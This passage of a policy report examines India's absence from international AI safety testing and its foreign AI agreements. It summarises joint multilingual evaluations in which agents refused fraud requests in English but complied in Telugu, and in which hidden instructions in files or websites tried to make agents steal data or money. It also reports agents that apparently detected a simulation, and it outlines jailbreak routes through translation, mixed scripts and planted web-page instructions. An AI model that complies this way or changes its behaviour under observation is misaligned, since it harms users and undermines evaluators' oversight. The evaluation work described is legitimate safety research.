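The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally slightly less safe than those in English, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts safely.

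The AI grader was unreliable in several languages, disagreeing with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed because a model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. These figures are only indicative, since they come from a single run and most languages had few human graders.

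The same nine participants then tested AI agents equipped with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise to July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

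One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the scores in the earlier exercise, but the tasks and models were different. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed if it couldn't complete a harmless request for technical reasons. In English, this happened in about 30% of the tasks with harmless requests. Occasionally, an agent also appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with a real bank account.

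The United Kingdom led the second strand, on hacking, which was safety cooperation in the narrow sense because it jointly evaluated a dangerous capability. With the European AI Office and Australia, the UK institute gave two open models 119 "capture the flag" problems, in which an agent must break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. The testers changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of benchmark had the greatest effect on success. One model often used up its text allowance on the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance barely improved its results. Ten attempts at each problem gave hardly more certainty than five, so future testers could run half as many.

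Two members can also run a test without the others. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage in Realistic Workplace Scenario* (Werner, January 2026) reports a joint exercise by the Korean and Singaporean institutes. The institutes gave agents 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer service. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, agents could complete a task and still mishandle the data. An exercise of this size would be a realistic first project for India and a single partner.

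There was no public record of a fourth network-wide exercise by the start of December 2026. The members had moved on to writing guidance, including advice from the UK AI Security Institute on keeping logs and finding errors in test code.

### Who tested Telugu and Hindi

Canada's institute handled Telugu in both exercises. In the first, a single native speaker corrected the machine translations and graded the answers. Many of the prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so mistakes could carry over twice. One of the two models gave more than 75% of its answers in English, and both sometimes invented material unrelated to the question.

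Even so, the Canadian team found faults that an English test would have missed. The team asked both models how to run an advertising campaign using a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both refused in English, but in Telugu one gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short note on ethics, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the note. In the later exercise, the team told both agents to pose as customer service staff and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both refused in English but complied in Telugu.

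Singapore's institute added Hindi to the agent exercise. The two agents passed about 37% of the Hindi tasks on average, three percentage points below their English result. The AI graders did worse, and one disagreed with people on 52% of the Hindi tasks about leaks. Singapore's team also adapted some details for India, replacing a Kenyan mobile company with Airtel and some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system.

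Foreign institutes can therefore test models in Indian languages without India's participation. But Canada and Singapore mostly translated tasks written for other countries. An Indian team could have written its own tasks, about fake loan apps or calls from fraudsters posing as police officers, and provided more than one or two graders.

### India's status in the network

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which names the United Kingdom as the network's coordinator and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

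| Date | Event | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul statement on linking institutes | At the summit, but did not sign |
| November 2024 | Network's first meeting and pilot | Not a member |
| February and July 2025 | Exercises on languages and agents | Not a participant |
| December 2025 | San Diego meeting | Not a member |
| February 2026 | Network discussions at the New Delhi summit | Summit host, but not a member |
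| Start of December 2026 | Latest position | No public record of joining |

The network came to India for the New Delhi summit. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the same ten members that month and said they would meet there to compare lessons and agree priorities. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also expected the network's discussions to continue at the summit. Indian officials may have attended or spoken to members informally, but neither statement describes India as an observer.

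No later announcement of Indian membership had appeared by December, so India was most likely still not a member. Whether it was an observer is less certain, because a country could attend meetings without a public announcement.

India may be absent partly because the IndiaAI Safety Institute is unfinished, but that doesn't rule out membership. Participants in the joint exercises include "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes, so MeitY could presumably have nominated another body.

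### The UK–Australia memorandum

The UK and Australia, both members of the network, signed a bilateral agreement on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute will exchange information on what frontier models can do, research emerging risks and develop good practice for evaluations. They will focus particularly on cyberattacks and how AI could strengthen defences against them. The agreement could also lead to staff exchanges.

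By the five-step test, the agreement is better designed than most of India's agreements but incomplete. All its subjects are technical safety work, though the press release does not name a first test or research project. The responsible bodies are clear, and both are safety institutes. Under the British–Indian technology agreement of 2024, by contrast, the AI work went to ministries and universities. The press release mentions no money and gives no staff numbers or starting date for the exchanges. It also announces no output, as expected on the day of signing.

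At the start of December 2026, the memorandum was only six months old. A research paper or secondment agreed in May could easily still have been in preparation, so it is too early to count the agreement as delivered. It will also be hard to attribute later work to the memorandum. For example, both countries support the network's guidance on evaluations, which covers one of the memorandum's subjects but was produced by the wider group.

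British and Australian testers ran the same hacking problems in the 2025 exercise and compared the results before their ministers signed a bilateral agreement. India, by contrast, promised to cooperate with the EU on testing before the two sides had tested anything together. A small joint test might do more to start that work than another agreement.

### What a newcomer has to bring

Kenya is the best guide to the minimum needed to take part, since it has the lowest average income of any member and probably the least money to spend on testing. Its team had four people in each of the two 2025 exercises, judging by the order of names in the contributor lists.

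In the agent exercise, the Kenyan team graded the answers in Kiswahili and wrote up the results. It found that one agent refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information. The team also wrote ten new fraud tasks with simulated tools, and the other participants translated these tasks into their own languages. One of the tasks used the fake mobile-money link that exposed the fault in Telugu. Kenya also helped analyse the hacking results, although it did not run those tests.

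Singapore's institute ran the main tests on fraud and leaks and gave the other teams grading instructions and a tool for calculating scores, so a new participant could join without its own testing platform or large computers. It did need native speakers who could apply the grading rules consistently, and enough programming knowledge to translate 132 simulated tools without breaking them. Names were a common problem. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail even if it acted correctly.

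Countries with more resources took on more work. France ran a variation of the tests on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the language exercise. India could have done something similar by nominating a university team. *IndiBias*, for example, had already presented a test in Hindi and English.

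India had the languages, researchers and computing power to take on Kenya's role, but it had no working institute to put forward a team. It would also have needed the members' consent to join. In their announcements of December 2025 and February 2026, the members did not explain how a country joins.

### Have the tests reduced risk?

A sceptic could argue that the network has improved its methods without making anyone much safer. The institutes designed the pilot to study testing, not to find new risks. In the two later exercises, they did not reveal which model produced which result, so a bank choosing an AI agent couldn't use the findings to avoid the worse one. Their later guidance is also limited to automated use of existing tests and leaves out red-teaming and evaluations of agents, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* from Australia's Department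 of Industry, Science and Resources.

The best argument for the pilot is that governments need reliable testing methods before they can act on results. Until the three teams corrected their code, they appeared to disagree about a model because they were scoring it differently. Two governments have to trust each other's measurements before they can respond together to a dangerous model.

The work has also reached AI developers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the language exercise as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. It applies that lesson to some of the most serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads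 the non-profit Partnership on AI, counts the network among the most tangible policy innovations of the AI summits.

Neither the citation nor the praise shows that a developer fixed a model because of these tests. The Canadian team tried one possible fix, a small program that screens requests before they reach the agent. It flagged as harmful 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. However, 50 of the 79 tasks about sensitive information began with a harmless request. If the team screened all 79, the filter also flagged many harmless requests and would block many ordinary users.

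There is little evidence so far that the joint exercises have reduced risk. They were still useful because they found agents that refused to commit fraud in English but agreed to it in Telugu. The next step would be for a developer to correct such a fault and for the institutes to run the same test again.

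## Agreements with foreign companies and international bodies

The joint tests that national institutes have published relied largely on models that anyone can download, but testing a company's unreleased model requires the company's consent. Indian bodies have signed memoranda with several technology companies since 2023, and leading AI developers made two voluntary pledges at India's summit in February 2026. India has also joined an international health network and offered to host a public collection of safety tools. The companies' best-documented contributions were to skills and language technology. The international bodies worked on safety more directly, but their clearest documented step by the start of December 2026 was a call for testing tools.

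### The 2023 memoranda with Meta, Google and IBM

In February 2024 Mausam Noor, a member of the upper house of India's Parliament (the Rajya Sabha), asked the government what its work with Google had achieved and whether it planned to work with other technology companies. The minister's written answer, *Government Partnership for Machine Learning Applications* (Rajya Sabha, 2024), includes three AI memoranda from 2023.

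| Company | Signed | Indian side | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2023 | IndiaAI | A framework for AI and emerging technologies |
| Google India | September 2023 | Digital India Bhashini Division, the government's language technology body | Advancing AI and promoting language inclusivity |
| IBM India | October 2023 | Three bodies that work with MeitY | Faster innovation in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology |

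The minister gave no outcomes for any of them, though the oldest was only about six months old. He did report results from earlier work by Google. In 2018, Google signed a statement of intent with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, that promised training for officials, research grants, help for start-ups and hackathons. Google told NITI Aayog that it had piloted flood forecasts around Patna in 2018 and extended them across India by 2020, covering 200 million people. MeitY passed these figures to Parliament without adding its own assessment.

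Flood forecasting, like the EU–India weather research, uses AI without making AI systems safer. The Google memorandum's aim of language inclusivity could include safety work, such as testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Assamese, as well as work that helps people use AI, such as improving an Assamese translator.

The minister's answer gave broad subjects and Indian partners for the Google and IBM memoranda, but no budget or deadline. The Meta memorandum was more closely related to safety. IndiaAI and Meta said they would promote responsible AI by jointly developing "comprehensive tools and guidelines". They also planned joint research using Meta's Llama language models, its No Language Left Behind translation technology and its Massively Multilingual Speech technology. These models are useful to safety testers because researchers can study them closely. But Meta had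 built all three before it signed the memorandum, so they were not results of it.

### Meta's centre at IIT Jodhpur

IndiaAI and Meta later announced Srijan, a centre for generative AI at IIT Jodhpur. According to domain-b's *IndiaAI, Meta and IIT Jodhpur join to set up Center*, Meta promised Rs 7.5 crore (Rs 75 million) over three years, and IndiaAI would support the centre's researchers. The partners wanted to teach AI skills to 100,000 young developers and entrepreneurs in the same period, partly through hackathons and workshops on open-source language models.

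Meta's contribution was small for a plan of that size. Spending all of it on training would provide Rs 750 per person and leave nothing for research. Other partners could cover some of the cost. One is the national council for technical education, which joined Meta and IndiaAI in a linked skills programme.

*IndiaAI and Meta announces plans for collaboration* lists "responsible and ethical AI technologies" among the aims of the Srijan centre. The phrase could cover safety research, such as a study of how easily users can bypass Llama's refusals in Hindi, but it could equally cover a lecture on ethics in a programming course. Srijan had a purpose, responsible bodies, funding and a three-year period, so it was much better specified as a skills project than as a safety project.

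IIT Jodhpur's machine unlearning project is separate from the university's work with Meta. A December 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha lists it under the IndiaAI Mission's own safety programme. Researchers on the two efforts may well share ideas and equipment, but crediting Meta would require evidence that its money or staff contributed to the project.

### The New Delhi pledges on usage data and languages

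On 19 February 2026, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of the signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, puts the total at 13. The official text is among the summit documents on IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page.

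In the first pledge, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised findings that combine many users' activity, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). MeitY wanted evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

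This pledge is mainly about economics, although Fortune calls both pledges safety commitments. A figure for how many Indian accountants use a chatbot does not show whether its tax advice is correct. Usage data could still help safety testers choose what to check. For example, if a company reported that many people asked its chatbot in Bengali about medicines, testers would have good reason to check those answers first.

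The second pledge, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is much closer to technical safety work. Accounts differ on what it commits a company to do. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" for developers to evaluate their models in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all five of the global companies above belong, describes the commitments as recognising the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and develop such evaluations. A company could make progress on the Forum's reading by helping to design a test, whereas the paper's reading would require it to run one.

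Bhatia and colleagues warn that the pledge could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, including those from tests they run themselves, and to tell the communities they consulted what they changed afterwards. A useful report would name the model, the languages and the type of harm, and give a separate result for each language, because good scores in French could hide a dangerous failure in Odia if the results were averaged.

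The Forum returned to the subject in its July 2026 brief on CBRN and cyber risks. The brief describes methods for multilingual tests but gives no company's results, so it is evidence that the Forum has worked on the problem, but not that any signatory has kept its pledge. It also mentions a plan to expand AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, from English, French and Chinese to languages including Hindi and Tamil. A published Hindi score for a signatory's model would be much stronger evidence of delivery, although MLCommons would deserve some of the credit.

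### The companies' case for language coverage

The Forum's main argument is that an attacker whose request a model refuses in English can translate it into a language where the model's safety training is weaker. The joint tests showed this in Telugu. Developers rarely do safety training outside English, and when they do, they usually cover only a few widely used languages.

Besides translation, attackers can mix languages in a single message or write one language in another's script. Many people in India already do both when they type Hindi in Latin letters and add English words. A filter that recognises a dangerous request in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, may miss the same words in Latin letters, even though the model can interpret them. Attackers can also hide an instruction in a Tamil web page for an AI agent to read.

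Language coverage can also expose dangerous capabilities, so it can be safety work in the narrow sense. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in non-English sources, so an English-only test can underestimate the help a model could give. Local conditions matter too, because an answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere could give an attacker real assistance where the government controls access to biological materials poorly.

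Testing models for harm in Indian languages can reasonably be counted as safety work, but not every improvement in those languages can. According to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*, Anthropic has a company-wide programme to improve model quality by gathering better training data in ten languages widely spoken in India, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Better data may help a model recognise a harmful request in Urdu, but greater fluency could also let it give a criminal clearer instructions. Only a test of its refusals would show which effect was larger.

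Companies also have commercial reasons to improve their models in these languages. The Decoder reports that India is the second-largest market for both ChatGPT, which has 100 million weekly users there, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Companies would probably do this work without any pledge. The pledge matters more for tests that could embarrass a company and bring in no customers.

These tests are hard to do well. Bhatia and colleagues note that a health test translated from English may miss the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. They cite Samiksha as a better example. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, developed this set of evaluations with community health workers, who explained which terms people use to ask about their health and how long they want the answers to be. Samiksha is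 useful for safety in the broad sense, but Bhatia and colleagues do not present it as a result of the New Delhi pledge, so it is not evidence that Microsoft kept its promise.

Tests on weapons or hacking need people who know both the subject and the language, and these are even scarcer. The tests also create security risks, because every translator or grading service that handles the prompts could leak them. Export controls may also limit who can see the prompts. The Forum recommends working with government safety institutes, which can bring local experts together and provide secure computers. India has many suitable experts, but its institute was not yet able to organise them.

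### Model access for Indian testers

An Indian team can already do some testing without a company's help. It can download an open model such as Llama, or pay for an ordinary account with a commercial chatbot and send it prompts. The account gives access to a finished product, which may combine the model with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

This limits what the team can learn. Suppose the chatbot refuses a request in English but answers it in Marathi. The model may have failed to recognise the danger, or a classifier may have missed it, and the remedy depends on which failed. The Forum notes that researchers do not yet know which kind of failure explains weaker safety outside English. To find out, testers have to examine the model and the product separately, and for a closed model only the developer can allow that.

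Bhatia and colleagues argue that AI companies' current policies neither encourage nor enable independent evaluation. Some companies run access programmes for researchers but choose who takes part. The article also reports growing pressure for legal protection for people who test models in good faith, similar to the protection some software companies give security researchers. Such protection would help Indian universities even if India's government never signed an access agreement.

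Neither New Delhi pledge includes a commitment to give outsiders access. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has separately given an Indian public body special access to a model for testing. Support for Indian public services is not evidence of such access. For example, Anthropic says it is helping Adalat AI set up a national WhatsApp helpline for people with pending court cases. The helpline would use a model, but someone would still need to check how often it gives litigants misleading information about hearings.

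### HealthAI: early warnings and a directory

On 4 September 2025, India joined the Global Regulatory Network of HealthAI, an international organisation for responsible AI in health care that does not sell medical AI systems. The agreement was between HealthAI, IndiaAI and the National Institute for Research in Digital Health and Data Science, part of the Indian Council of Medical Research. According to HealthAI (2025), the United Kingdom was the first to join the network, in June 2025, followed by Singapore. HealthAI planned to start with ten "pioneer" countries.

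The network offers its members early warnings of emerging risks and access to a global directory of registered AI health tools. For example, a British hospital might find that a scan-reading program misses tumours in women with dense breast tissue. If the network passed this on, Indian hospitals using the same program could check their own results before more patients were harmed. The directory would help them identify the product. This would be safety data sharing in a broad sense, and it would not depend on the manufacturer admitting the fault.

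India's Ministry of Electronics & IT described the work a little more precisely than HealthAI did. According to its *Fair, Secure and Efficient AI-driven Solutions in Health Sectors Solidifies India's Position* (2025), the partners were to share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinical settings. Neither announcement gives a budget or explains who would issue a warning, how quickly, or what an Indian hospital should do on receiving one.

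The choice of Indian partners could also slow the response to a faulty program. HealthAI describes its network as one for health regulators, but its Indian partners are a research institute and a body that promotes AI across the economy. India's medical device regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, is not a party to the agreement. The research institute could study the program, but it would have to alert the regulator to get it off the market.

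It is unconfirmed whether India has added a tool to the directory, or sent or received a warning. HealthAI promises these services to members, so some of this activity may never be public. The agreement passes the first two of the five steps because it names activities and responsible bodies, but the announcements alone are not evidence that anyone has used the network. A dated alert that India had acted on would be better evidence than another statement about the partnership.

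### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to be a public repository of tools for checking AI systems in any field. Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, presented an early version before the summit. He called it a "Trust Commons" and said it would cover bias, deepfakes and watermarking, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. He also proposed a common fund to support it and a separate repository of AI applications.

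The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI developed the idea. *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, describes a meeting where members considered whether a repository of datasets, benchmarks and tools was needed. Balaraman Ravindran, the centre's head, helped write the resulting framework.

The summit produced two projects, the Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons. The Global AI Impact Commons is for examples of AI in use that other countries could copy, such as an application that advises farmers. The Trusted AI Commons is for safety resources, which could include a test of whether such an application's advice is safe. The summit declaration describes the Trusted AI Commons as a "non-binding and voluntary collaborative platform" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*).

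CPPR gives the fullest account of how the Trusted AI Commons should work. It would be "federated", meaning that organisations would keep their own resources and the Commons would make them available together. It would include benchmarks, auditing software and red-teaming frameworks. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and contributors would volunteer. This account does not mention Singh's common fund.

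By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework. The United States did not endorse it. The endorsers included Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which all belong to the international testing network that India has not joined. The Commons gives India a way to receive tools from foreign institutes without joining their network.

It has already produced one joint activity. On 17 February the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also studies AI policy, held a session on open-source safety tools in New Delhi. The co-hosts included the India AI Impact Summit, the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla, Mistral AI and the safety group ROOST. The organisers invited developers anywhere to submit tools for measuring and monitoring AI safety, with a deadline of 31 March. They would add selected tools to the OECD's existing online catalogue and use the submissions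 to shape the "upcoming" Commons.

The call had a clear task, named organisers and a deadline. It also brought together Indian organisers and a foreign safety institute on technical work, which few of India's bilateral agreements had done. But inviting people to submit tools involves much less cooperation than building one together. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026), from the Global Partnership on AI, lists contributing to the Commons among the partnership's planned work, so the OECD channel continued after the session. Neither document names a tool that came from the call.

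In The Indian Express' *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI*, an interview after the summit, Ravindran said India would host and manage the Commons repository at first, but that the IndiaAI Mission still had to "identify a suitable vehicle" for doing so. He said the Commons would begin with existing tools from organisations such as his own centre and Google, under very liberal licences, and would not commission new ones immediately.

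There was no public record of a working Commons website by the start of December 2026. The Commons was meant to be a repository anyone could use, which would have to be easy to find, so it probably had not opened. It had no known contents to assess. The IndiaAI Safety Institute had a similar delay.

The Commons may have a limited effect even after it opens. CPPR warns that it includes no binding agreement to audit AI systems already in use, so a government could endorse it and never run a test. CPPR also argues that shared benchmarks would be a real gain for countries such as Nigeria or Tanzania, which could use them to check a system's fairness before buying it. The benefit depends largely on whether someone adapts the tools. A link to an English test that is already free online would only save testers some searching, whereas a Marathi version rewritten by native speakers, with instructions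 for grading the answers, would let them do something they could not do before.

### Which partners gave safety testers more?

A company can correct faults in its own model, which an international body cannot do. If an Indian team showed Google that Gemini gave dangerous advice in Kannada, Google could change the model for every user. But companies also decide what access to grant and which results to publish. International bodies can gather tools from many countries and pass on warnings that a developer would rather keep quiet, but they depend on volunteers and cannot force a developer to act.

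The documented evidence suggests that international bodies gave safety testers slightly more than foreign companies did. The call for open-source tools was specifically about safety, and the OECD catalogue where they would be listed was already online. The centre in Jodhpur, the clearest product of the company memoranda, had more definite funding, but its main measurable goal was to train developers. The most useful company resources, downloadable models and Samiksha, are not documented as coming from an agreement with the Indian government.

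This narrow lead could easily change, because the companies have more to offer. Ravindran already expects the Commons to use tools from Google. Google could contribute a Kannada safety test and its own models' scores on it. Indian testers could then repeat the test on the public version of Gemini without a special agreement, but they would still need Google's permission to run it on the next version before release.

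## Why India's partnerships centred on compute, talent and inclusion

India's AI agreements with foreign partners mostly concern computing power (compute), skills, investment and wider access to AI. Few mention safety testing, and the partners that promised it had few visible results by late 2026. Five explanations for this are plausible: India's domestic priorities, its shortage of testers and of access to models, its diplomacy, what its partners had to offer, and a system that rewards officials for signing agreements. These explanations overlap, but some fit the record much better than others.

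### Priorities in the domestic budget

One possible explanation is that India sought foreign help in areas it was already funding at home. The table shows how the government divided the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay. The amounts come from a minister's reply to Parliament, reported in Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*, and Financial Express still reported the same amounts in late 2026.

| Component | Outlay, Rs crore | Share |
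|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models (IndiaAI Innovation Centre) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The Mission allocates 223 times as much to compute as to safety, and five times as much to overheads. If it divided the entire safety budget among its thirteen research projects, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore (Rs 16 million), with nothing left for the safety institute. Meta has promised the Srijan centre Rs 7.5 crore, more than a third of the government's five-year safety budget.

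India's foreign agreements have similar priorities. Japan offered support for data centres and AIKosh, the Mission's data-sharing platform. Meta funded skills training. The 2026 partnership with the United States covers processors and venture capital.

The government has also prioritised using AI over building the most advanced systems. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that use cases largely drove India's AI strategy, so large general-purpose models had limited value for it. The February 2026 budget continued this approach. According to *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, mentioned AI about 11 times in her speech, on subjects such as farming, customs checks and schools, but announced no large investment in frontier models. Ministries that mainly want reliable tools for uses such as crop advice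 have less reason to ask foreign institutes how to test models for hacking skills.

But the shares in the table understate how much the government cares about safety, because processors cost far more than testers. Some relevant work also has its own budget. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) lists Rs 269 crore for CERT-In in 2026–27 alone, 13 times the Mission's safety outlay for five years. STQC, MeitY's testing and certification body, gets another Rs 169 crore. Neither sum is for testing AI models, but both bodies already employ people who check the security or quality of technology.

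Domestic priorities therefore explain the choice of subjects well, but they are a weaker explanation for why the few safety promises were not kept, since a joint test of a free model would have cost very little.

### What the Mission spent on safety

By the start of December 2026, the government had not published how much it had spent on the safety component. The closest official source, a 13 February answer to the Rajya Sabha, gives the outlay for each component but only a combined figure for the money received. According to veda.ng, a personal blog that compares the Mission's published figures, that total was Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February, or 3.9% of the five-year outlay.

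Safety spending could have been above or below that rate. The Mission chose its first eight safety projects in October 2024, quite early on, so they may have received money sooner than most. But the institute was still looking for a director in mid-2026 and can't have spent much on salaries.

The ministry told the Standing Committee that the safety component's targets for 2025–26 were a framework for ethical AI and eight Indian tools. It also wrote that the Mission had already achieved "many" of its targets for the year, without saying which. Neither safety target required testing a particular model or working with a foreign partner, so officials could meet both without conducting a joint evaluation.

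### Did India deliver the computing power?

The Mission set out to provide at least 10,000 GPUs and had more than 45,000 available by June 2026, but the government spent far less on the Mission as a whole than it had planned. The number of GPUs supports one objection to the other explanations, that India delivered compute but not safety and so can carry out a plan when it wants to. The shortfall in overall spending weakens that objection.

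| Financial year | Original budget, Rs crore | Revised budget, Rs crore | Spent, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet set | Not yet known |

The Standing Committee reported these figures, and PRS Legislative Research, an independent body that analyses Indian budgets, gives rounded versions of them. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the Mission had spent Rs 276 crore, less than 3% of its outlay.

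MeitY told the committee that it had spent the first phase setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that work had since accelerated. It asked for another Rs 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and received half. Officials called the smaller budget a deliberate strategy, according to telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*. But ThePrint quotes the committee's concern that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to give it enough money at the start of the year.

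The other complaint is that most of the GPUs sit idle. In late 2026, Financial Express put the idle share at nearly 80%, citing "a recent report". The number most likely comes from an Economic Times story published in March 2026. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reproduces the story's opening, which says that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs.

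According to veda.ng, the newspaper relied on a letter from IndiaAI to the cloud companies that own the machines. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. IndiaAI had never assigned some 20,500 of the roughly 25,700 idle GPUs, so the main problem was getting GPUs to users, although more than 5,000 also sat unused after assignment. The newspaper blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and customers who were short of money.

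The letter is not public, so its figures are known only from a press report. They date from March or earlier, before the pool grew to 45,000. The general claim still looks right, however. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study published on 27 October 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes India's domestic compute as "severely underutilized" despite the subsidies.

A GPU shortage can exist alongside idle GPUs if the idle ones are the wrong type or allocated to the wrong users. After the February 2026 summit, the Indian developer Sarvam AI warned that users of its new chatbot might have to join a waiting list because it had limited compute, according to Business Standard's *This Indian company is set to build a $2 billion AI hub*. The Mission's advertised price of Rs 65 an hour, for example, is close to what veda.ng found for basic GPUs in an official price list of May 2025, while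 an H100, a powerful chip used to train large models, cost Rs 153 on demand.

Most of the money for compute supported Indian model developers. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that they received over 85% of more than Rs 1,100 crore in compute subsidies "disbursed". "Disbursed" is probably too strong, because the whole Mission had received only about Rs 401 crore when the think tank published its analysis, so some of the subsidy must have been approved but unpaid. The press has reported a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore for Sarvam alone, almost five times the entire safety outlay.

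By August 2026, 237 projects had used the subsidised compute, and later in the year the government presented three models from two Indian companies. The Mission had therefore made much more progress on compute than on safety, though it was slow on both. The compute is weak evidence that foreign partnerships work when India cares about the subject, because most of it came from private cloud companies in India under the Mission's own scheme, without a foreign government's help.

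### Too few testers, and little access to models

India may have avoided promising joint tests because it couldn't carry them out. Its safety institute had no known testers, and no developer is known to have given an Indian public body special access to an unreleased model. Indian companies also have little experience training frontier models.

Soket AI's EKA-1, the largest of the three models presented in late 2026, has 26 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). Llama-3.1, which three foreign institutes tested in 2024, has 405 billion. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but the Mission had set a target of models with more than 100 billion. Rhodium Group writes that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". A shortage of money is one reason. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in a year, 0.6% of global private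 equity and venture funds, according to Financial Express's account of the Rhodium study.

Smaller countries show that this explanation is incomplete. Kenya trains no frontier models either, yet it took part in each of the 2025 exercises with a team of four. Singapore gave the safety role to a centre it already had. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, pointed this out in *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024), three months before India announced its own institute. Neither country needed special access, because the tests mostly used open models.

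India could have asked several bodies to do the same, including CERT-In, STQC and the universities that run its safety projects. The government says researchers will be able to use the three new models through AIKosh, and India could also have made a modest but useful contribution by offering EKA-1 for a joint test in Hindi and Japanese.

Lack of capacity probably explains why India has no documented tests of unreleased frontier models, because nobody at its institute could have promised a developer to keep the models secure. It doesn't explain why India was absent from tests of open models, where the shortage was mainly organisational.

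### A voice of the Global South

India presents itself as a voice of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many of them have few processors, few AI specialists and models that work badly in local languages. A government that wants to lead these countries has good reason to talk about access first, because a promise of cheaper compute matters more to most of them than the results of a hacking test.

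India's own statements fit this well. On 7 July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke in Geneva at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he described India's philosophy as "AI for all" and said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. He also set out safety principles, calling for human oversight and for preventing misuse, but IANS reports no offer to test anything.

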